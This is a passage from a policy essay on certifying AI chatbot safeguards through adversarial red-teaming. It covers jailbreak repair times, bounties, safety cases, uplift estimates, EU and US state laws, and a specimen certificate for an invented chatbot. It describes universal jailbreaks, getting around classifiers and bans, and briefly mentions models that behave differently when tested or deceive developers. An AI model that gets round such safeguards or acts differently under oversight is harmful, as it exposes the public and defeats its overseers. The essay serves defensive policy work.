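Both cases compare well with ordinary software. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, examined 1,417 security flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which gives software makers 120 days to fix them. The median repair took between 96 and 119 days each year from 2016 to 2026. Repairs to Google's Chrome browser took 36 to 45 days in 2026. The comparison is rough, because an AI company can often add a filter without rewriting the product, and that filter may block only the reported technique.

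Attackers can be faster than any of these repairs. Among ordinary software flaws that entered a list of exploited flaws within 90 days of publication, the median delay was two to five days. Suppose criminals learn of a new universal jailbreak once a month on average, at random times. If each repair takes 18 days, they will have at least one working jailbreak about 45% of the time. If each repair takes two days, the figure falls to about 6%.

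Companies therefore need to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. Anthropic has proposed scoring each one by how much capability it gives an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easily it could be turned into a real attack and how easy it is to find. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar rating system in November, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). These scores rank jailbreaks by the damage they could do, so they do not provide the missing ranking of attacks by strength. A safeguard that blocks the most dangerous jailbreak may still let a milder one through.

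A company also has to hear about a jailbreak before it can fix it. Anthropic now lets anyone report cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 without a confidentiality agreement, but it doesn't pay for them. Anthropic and OpenAI pay for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but only if the finder has been accepted into a programme and agrees to keep the findings secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has an interest in companies taking outside testers more seriously. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

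## Whether certification should require real attacks

Someone who wants AI safeguards certified by real attacks could be claiming that no safeguard should be certified until skilled people have attacked it, that a safeguard that survives has earned a certificate, or that the law should make developers run the test. Each claim needs its own argument, because someone can accept one and reject the others. A buyer in 1590 could have refused any breastplate without a dent from a test shot, while knowing that a dent was not enough to show the armour was good and not wanting royal officials to decide how much powder went into the gun.

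### Certifying a safeguard that nobody has attacked

The main reason to require real attacks is that most of the twelve defences Nasr and colleagues studied had looked nearly perfect in their developers' own tests, then failed against attackers who adapted.

It is tempting to conclude that an untested defence deserves no credence at all. That is slightly too strong, as some invented numbers show. Suppose one new safeguard in ten is strong. Every strong safeguard passes a static test, but so do 90% of weak ones. A skilled team with a week to spare fails to break 80% of the strong ones and only 5% of the weak ones. If a safeguard survives the team, the chance that it is strong is

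(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 64%.

Before any test, the chance that the safeguard was strong was 10%, and passing the static test would have raised it only to 11%. An untested safeguard therefore deserves a little confidence, based on about how often similar safeguards have proved strong. A real attack is far more informative than a static test because weak safeguards seldom survive it.

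Some systems don't need to be tested with real attacks because they could not help a criminal even without safeguards. For example, a chatbot that gets school chemistry wrong hardly needs a classifier to stop it explaining nerve agents. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the argument for this an inability safety case. Following a British defence standard, the paper defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

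This is a good reason not to attack every system, but it exempts few of the ones that people worry about. OpenAI, for example, can't argue that GPT-6 Astra is incapable of cyberattacks after rating it "Critical" for them. Somebody also has to show that a model is incapable. Its refusals may hide what it can do, so testers have to get past them or use a version without them.

A few parts of a safeguard may be impossible to attack lawfully. A company can ban users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers, and can check identities to stop them from opening new accounts. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, suggest relying on expert judgement for illegal ways round such checks. For example, a tester who may not buy a stolen identity can ask a fraud investigator what one costs.

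### When red-teaming is theatre

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed industry exercises and research and found no clear agreement on what red-teaming meant or what part it should play in regulation. They thought companies might use it effectively in private, but warned that presenting it as "a panacea for every possible risk" came close to security theatre, which makes people feel safer without protecting them. They offered a set of questions to help plan better exercises.

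The charge of theatre was fair in January 2024 and still applies to any announcement that experts "extensively tested" a product if it doesn't report the hours spent or the results. It does not apply to all the testing since then. An exercise is theatre if it could not have produced a bad result, or if nobody would have acted on one. FAR.AI named the products it attacked, and the manufacturer of Grok 4.5 is unlikely to have staged the result that FAR.AI reported for it.

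GPT-5.6 is a less clear case. Before releasing the model, OpenAI blocked the jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute had found. The attacks were useful because they led to repairs, but they were a search for faults, and advertising them as a test that the model had passed would be misleading.

### Why surviving an attack is not enough

The best argument for treating surviving real attacks as sufficient for certification is that a developer can hire attackers who are better than the ones it fears. It can rank people roughly by skill, even though nobody can rank jailbreaks by strength. If six experts with inside knowledge fail for a month, a novice will probably fail too.

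Clymer and colleagues use this idea in their model safety case. Their imaginary developer is worried about novices, whom they define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Its red team has to be more competent than that on average, with good resources and a reason to try hard. But this is only one of more than a dozen claims in the argument. The developer also has to show that:

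- novices could not use the chatbot to cause the same kind of harm by another route
- the test questions resemble what a novice would ask
- the safeguards in use are at least as strong as those tested
- the model does not behave differently when it is being tested
- the developer can deal with a new weakness within a stated time, such as a month

If one of these is false, the red team's failure may be beside the point.

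In the proposed test, each attacker's results are plotted as a curve of forbidden requests answered against hours spent. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as an unguarded model's answer. The company tells attackers when it would have banned them and adds time to their total hours. It doesn't ban them because they would then spend their time opening accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get round the identity checks.

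The developer then has to work out whether that much delay would protect anyone. Clymer and colleagues use an "uplift model" to estimate how much the chatbot adds to the existing danger. In a much simplified version, again with invented numbers, 50 people a year each spend 100 days trying to make a weapon. Getting past the chatbot's safeguards takes 60 of those days and leaves 40 for the weapon.

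| Situation | Each person's chance of success | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| Chatbot without safeguards | 1% | 0.5 |
| Chatbot with safeguards | 0.2% | 0.1 |

The safeguards remove most of the added danger, but the guarded chatbot still doubles the original risk, adding one expected success every 20 years. The red team supplied the 60-day figure, but further attacks can't determine whether one more disaster every 20 years is acceptable.

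If someone posts a working jailbreak online, the 60 days shrink to a few minutes, and the danger returns to the level of the unguarded chatbot until the company fixes the flaw. One month of that adds as much risk as nine months of normal operation. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to keep working after release and to watch social media and black markets. They also suggest that the company buy jailbreaks on the black market once the price falls to what a novice might pay.

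This method's weak point is its reliance on expert surveys for some of its inputs. If 500 people a year were trying instead of 50, every figure in the last column would be ten times higher, even with the same red-team result. A safety case can easily look more exact than it is, but it is still better than a bare report that the safeguard survived, because a critic can see which number to dispute.

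### What the rules require now

The European Union's AI Act explicitly requires attack testing for some AI models. *Article 55*, in force since August 2025, covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models so capable and widely used that they could do serious harm across the EU. The European Commission says the article applies to only a small number of companies. Their duties include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model".

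The article sets no score that a model must reach. It also refers to testing the model, although separate classifiers may provide much of the protection, as they apparently did for GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator would need to see results both for the model alone and for the product with its safeguards. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, an explanatory passage of the Act, allows either internal or independent external testing, so a developer can still test its own model, like the smith who shot his own cuirass.

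Developers can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Under *Article 55*, developers who follow neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reported that the first draft of the code called for independent expert testing before deployment.

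According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the final code requires a developer to use independent external evaluators unless its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied, or it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The first exemption depends partly on how the two models perform on benchmarks. If those benchmarks measure ability, they are a poor guide to safeguards, because more capable models are not much harder to jailbreak. Developers could also use the second exemption often while so few people are qualified to do this work.

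New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. The governor signed the final amendments in March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), does not mention red-teaming or adversarial testing. It requires each large developer to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, its approach to using third parties to assess whether its protections work. With each new model, the developer must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, but read literally, the bill would allow it to report that none were.

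A developer that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. If its framework promises a month of outside attacks, it therefore has to arrange them, but the penalty has little effect on a developer that promises little. The state office in charge can consider further publication requirements, so it might still ask developers to publish attack results.

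Illinois will require an annual independent audit from 2028, which the California and New York laws do not, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the auditor checks whether a large developer has complied with the section on safety frameworks. That section includes the same item about third parties as New York's and does not mention attacks. Such an audit would be like inspecting a smith's workshop without shooting at his armour. A developer whose safeguards an expert could break in ten minutes might pass if it had done everything its framework described.

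The federal government relies on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that creates no legal duties. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it calls for an independent auditor or evaluator to assess whether each company's controls are working. Testing whether the controls work is better than checking whether the company followed its own plan, and the obvious way to test them is to attack them.

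But neither Mascellino nor The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) mentions red-teaming among the commitments. In an earlier set of voluntary promises, the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies did commit to "internal and external red-teaming" in areas including misuse and national security.

The six companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They have set no date for the auditors to finish.

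The government may also test some models itself. An executive order in June started a voluntary benchmarking process, which the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* called a shift toward caution. Goryachev's blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026) describes the resulting framework, which lets companies submit a model up to 30 days before release. That is long enough for a serious attack, since the UK institute needed six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5.

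### Should the law demand attacks?

A samurai who bought bad armour might die in it, so he had good reason to care how the smith had tested it. Most of a chatbot's customers are not the people a chemical attack would kill. They notice when a safeguard refuses a harmless question but seldom notice when it is weak, so competition for customers gives developers a reason to loosen their safeguards. This is the best argument for a legal requirement, because the strangers at risk have no other way to insist on a test.

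A pass is hard to define in law. Requiring that experts find no universal jailbreak would have kept every system the UK institute had tested by 2025 off the market, but accepting systems that experts could break would have meant certifying safeguards that officials knew would fail. A detailed legal test would also go out of date. The American standard for police vests went 15 years between its last two versions, while developers can train a safeguard against a published list of attacks in weeks.

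A legislature could avoid much of this by requiring the attack and a report of the result, without a fixed score. It could specify who the attackers are, how long they get and what they can see, and let them choose their methods. The EU's duty to conduct and document tests is a rough version of this.

Publication alone would not be enough. A poor result might put off a careful buyer, but most buyers are not the ones in danger. A regulator would also need the power to restrict a system after a bad result, at least in fields such as biological weapons. It would have to use judgement, so companies would complain, with some justification, that they could not know in advance what was good enough. But a fixed pass mark would be worse as long as nobody knows where to set it.

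### Choosing and paying the attackers

*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that the audit law relies on a profession that does not yet exist. Accounting firms know how to check a company against a written standard but still have to build expertise in advanced models. Specialist laboratories have that expertise but do not certify compliance, and many have research ties to the developers. The article compares this with electrical goods in the 1890s, when an insurance investigator founded Underwriters Laboratories because a manufacturer's claims about its own product were not evidence. The Malackowskis run an AI assurance company, so they would benefit from such a profession.

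They also write that the Illinois law forbids these research ties. That goes beyond the text, which forbids either party to have a "financial interest" in the other. An unpaid research project would probably not count as one, although it could still make an auditor reluctant to embarrass a partner.

The law also stops a developer from making an auditor's pay depend on the result. That rule is right for auditors, but attackers should earn more for breaking the system, as in Anthropic's bounties, so different people should do the two jobs. The attackers would get a prize for each failure they find, and an auditor on a fixed fee would check that the test was fair and sign the report.

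Relying on one kind of attacker would be a mistake, since other experts found universal jailbreaks that Anthropic's bounty participants had missed. A good test would combine hired specialists, automated search and an open bounty, and include at least one person who knows the restricted subject well enough to tell whether an answer is useful or only sounds impressive.

An auditor paid a fixed fee still isn't independent if the developer can hire a more lenient one next year. New York already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its law. A similar levy could pay for testers chosen by the regulator. A thousand hours of testing at $500 an hour would cost $500,000, or 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

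### Access, legal protection and publication

Some attackers should see only what a customer sees, because most criminals start there. Others should be able to read the company's policies, see the classifiers' scores and switch off individual protections. They will find holes sooner, which partly makes up for a test lasting weeks when criminals have years. Their results need a separate entry, since 60 hours with access to a classifier's scores is a different proof load from 60 hours without it.

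Illinois gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, but lets developers restrict note-taking and require auditors to work on the premises. An auditor could still review policies under those limits, but an attacker who can't keep notes would find it very hard to improve on earlier attempts.

People who test without an invitation have less protection. New York and Illinois both let members of the public report a "critical safety incident", but the definition covers actual harm, certain injuries and models that deceive their developers. A universal jailbreak that a researcher finds before anyone has used it does not meet that definition. New York's bill offers no specific protection for outside testers. Illinois has a category of "covered employee" for staff who deal with safety incidents, which does not include outside testers.

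Developers could help testers a lot by promising not to sue or ban those who test in good faith, report privately and delete dangerous answers. But a company's promise would not stop a prosecutor from charging them, and a successful attack may give the tester instructions that nobody should have. Only people with explicit government permission should therefore test weapons safeguards. Ordinary researchers could still test whether a model gives out, say, advice on shoplifting, and many jailbreaks would show up in those tests first.

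Publishing a jailbreak method would let anyone who read it use it, but a certificate can list the hours spent and the failures found without describing the method. Even this gives criminals some help. FAR.AI's results, for example, show which of four models was easiest to break, though that model was so easy to break that keeping the result secret would have given very little protection. A method that took experts weeks to find is worth much more to a criminal, so testers should withhold it at least until the developer has fixed the flaw and other companies have checked whether the method works on their models.

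Developers could also redact too much. Illinois lets them remove material from the published audit to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, if they describe and justify what they removed as far as those concerns allow. Almost any successful jailbreak could be removed for one of these reasons. A law that relied on certificates should list the entries that nobody may redact, including the version tested, the hours spent and the number of failures.

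### A specimen certificate

The best European proof records named the weapon, and the inscriptions Absolon describes gave the date, place, distance and result. A certificate for an AI safeguard needs more entries, because a safeguard has no dent for a buyer to inspect. This example certificate is for Larkfield 4, an invented chatbot from an invented company of the same name.

| Entry | Larkfield 4 |
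|---|---|
| System certified | Website and phone app, ordinary accounts; model build 4.2, classifier build 32 |
| Forbidden field | Making or spreading biological weapons |
| Requests | 40, written by two outside biologists; Larkfield did not see them before the test |
| What counts as a failure | Universal: one method gets at least 30 requests answered, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Partial: one method gets 10 to 29 answered |
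| Attackers | Six professional red-teamers, two of them trained biologists; hourly fee plus a prize for each failure |
| Access | Outside team of three: same as a customer. Inside team of three: written policies and live classifier scores; told of account bans but not banned |
| Time on classifier build 31 | 240 hours for each team; the longest effort by one person was 96 hours |
| Failures on build 31 | Outside team: one partial (12 requests) after 71 hours. Inside team: one universal (33 requests) after 58 hours and six bans |
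| Time on classifier build 32, after repair | Inside team only, 60 hours |
| Failures on build 32 | None; both earlier methods failed |
| False refusals on build 32 | 60 of 20,000 ordinary conversations (0.3%); 30 of 500 questions from working biologists (6%) |
| Tester and payer | Laboratory chosen by the regulator; paid from a levy on developers |
| Issued and expires | 5 April 2027; expires 5 October 2027, or on any change to the model, classifiers, settings or tools |
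| Exclusions | All other forbidden fields; programming interface; accounts with exemptions; agents and prompt injection; stolen or edited weights |

Nobody broke Larkfield's build 32, but the inside team had found one universal jailbreak in 240 hours on the previous build. Even if the repair had left the system just as easy to break by other methods, a team working at that rate would have found nothing in 60 hours about 78% of the time. A cautious reader should therefore assume that a skilled insider could probably break the new build too, within days.

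The six bans make the older result slightly less alarming. If a banned user needs three hours to get a new account, the jailbreak would have taken a real attacker about 76 hours instead of 58. An attacker without inside access would probably have needed longer, since the outside team spent 240 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. But that team did find a partial jailbreak that got answers to 12 requests, which could be enough for a trained biologist stuck on a single step.

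A hospital laboratory might care more about the false refusals, because its staff ask the kind of question that the classifier refused 6% of the time, not 0.3%. They might ask Larkfield for an exemption, but the certificate would no longer cover them if they got one.

Six months is a guess at how long the result will stay useful, and a new attack method could make it worthless sooner. The laboratory should therefore keep a public register and cancel the certificate if someone confirms a universal jailbreak that Larkfield has not fixed. A proof house does the same when an altered gun fails its new test.
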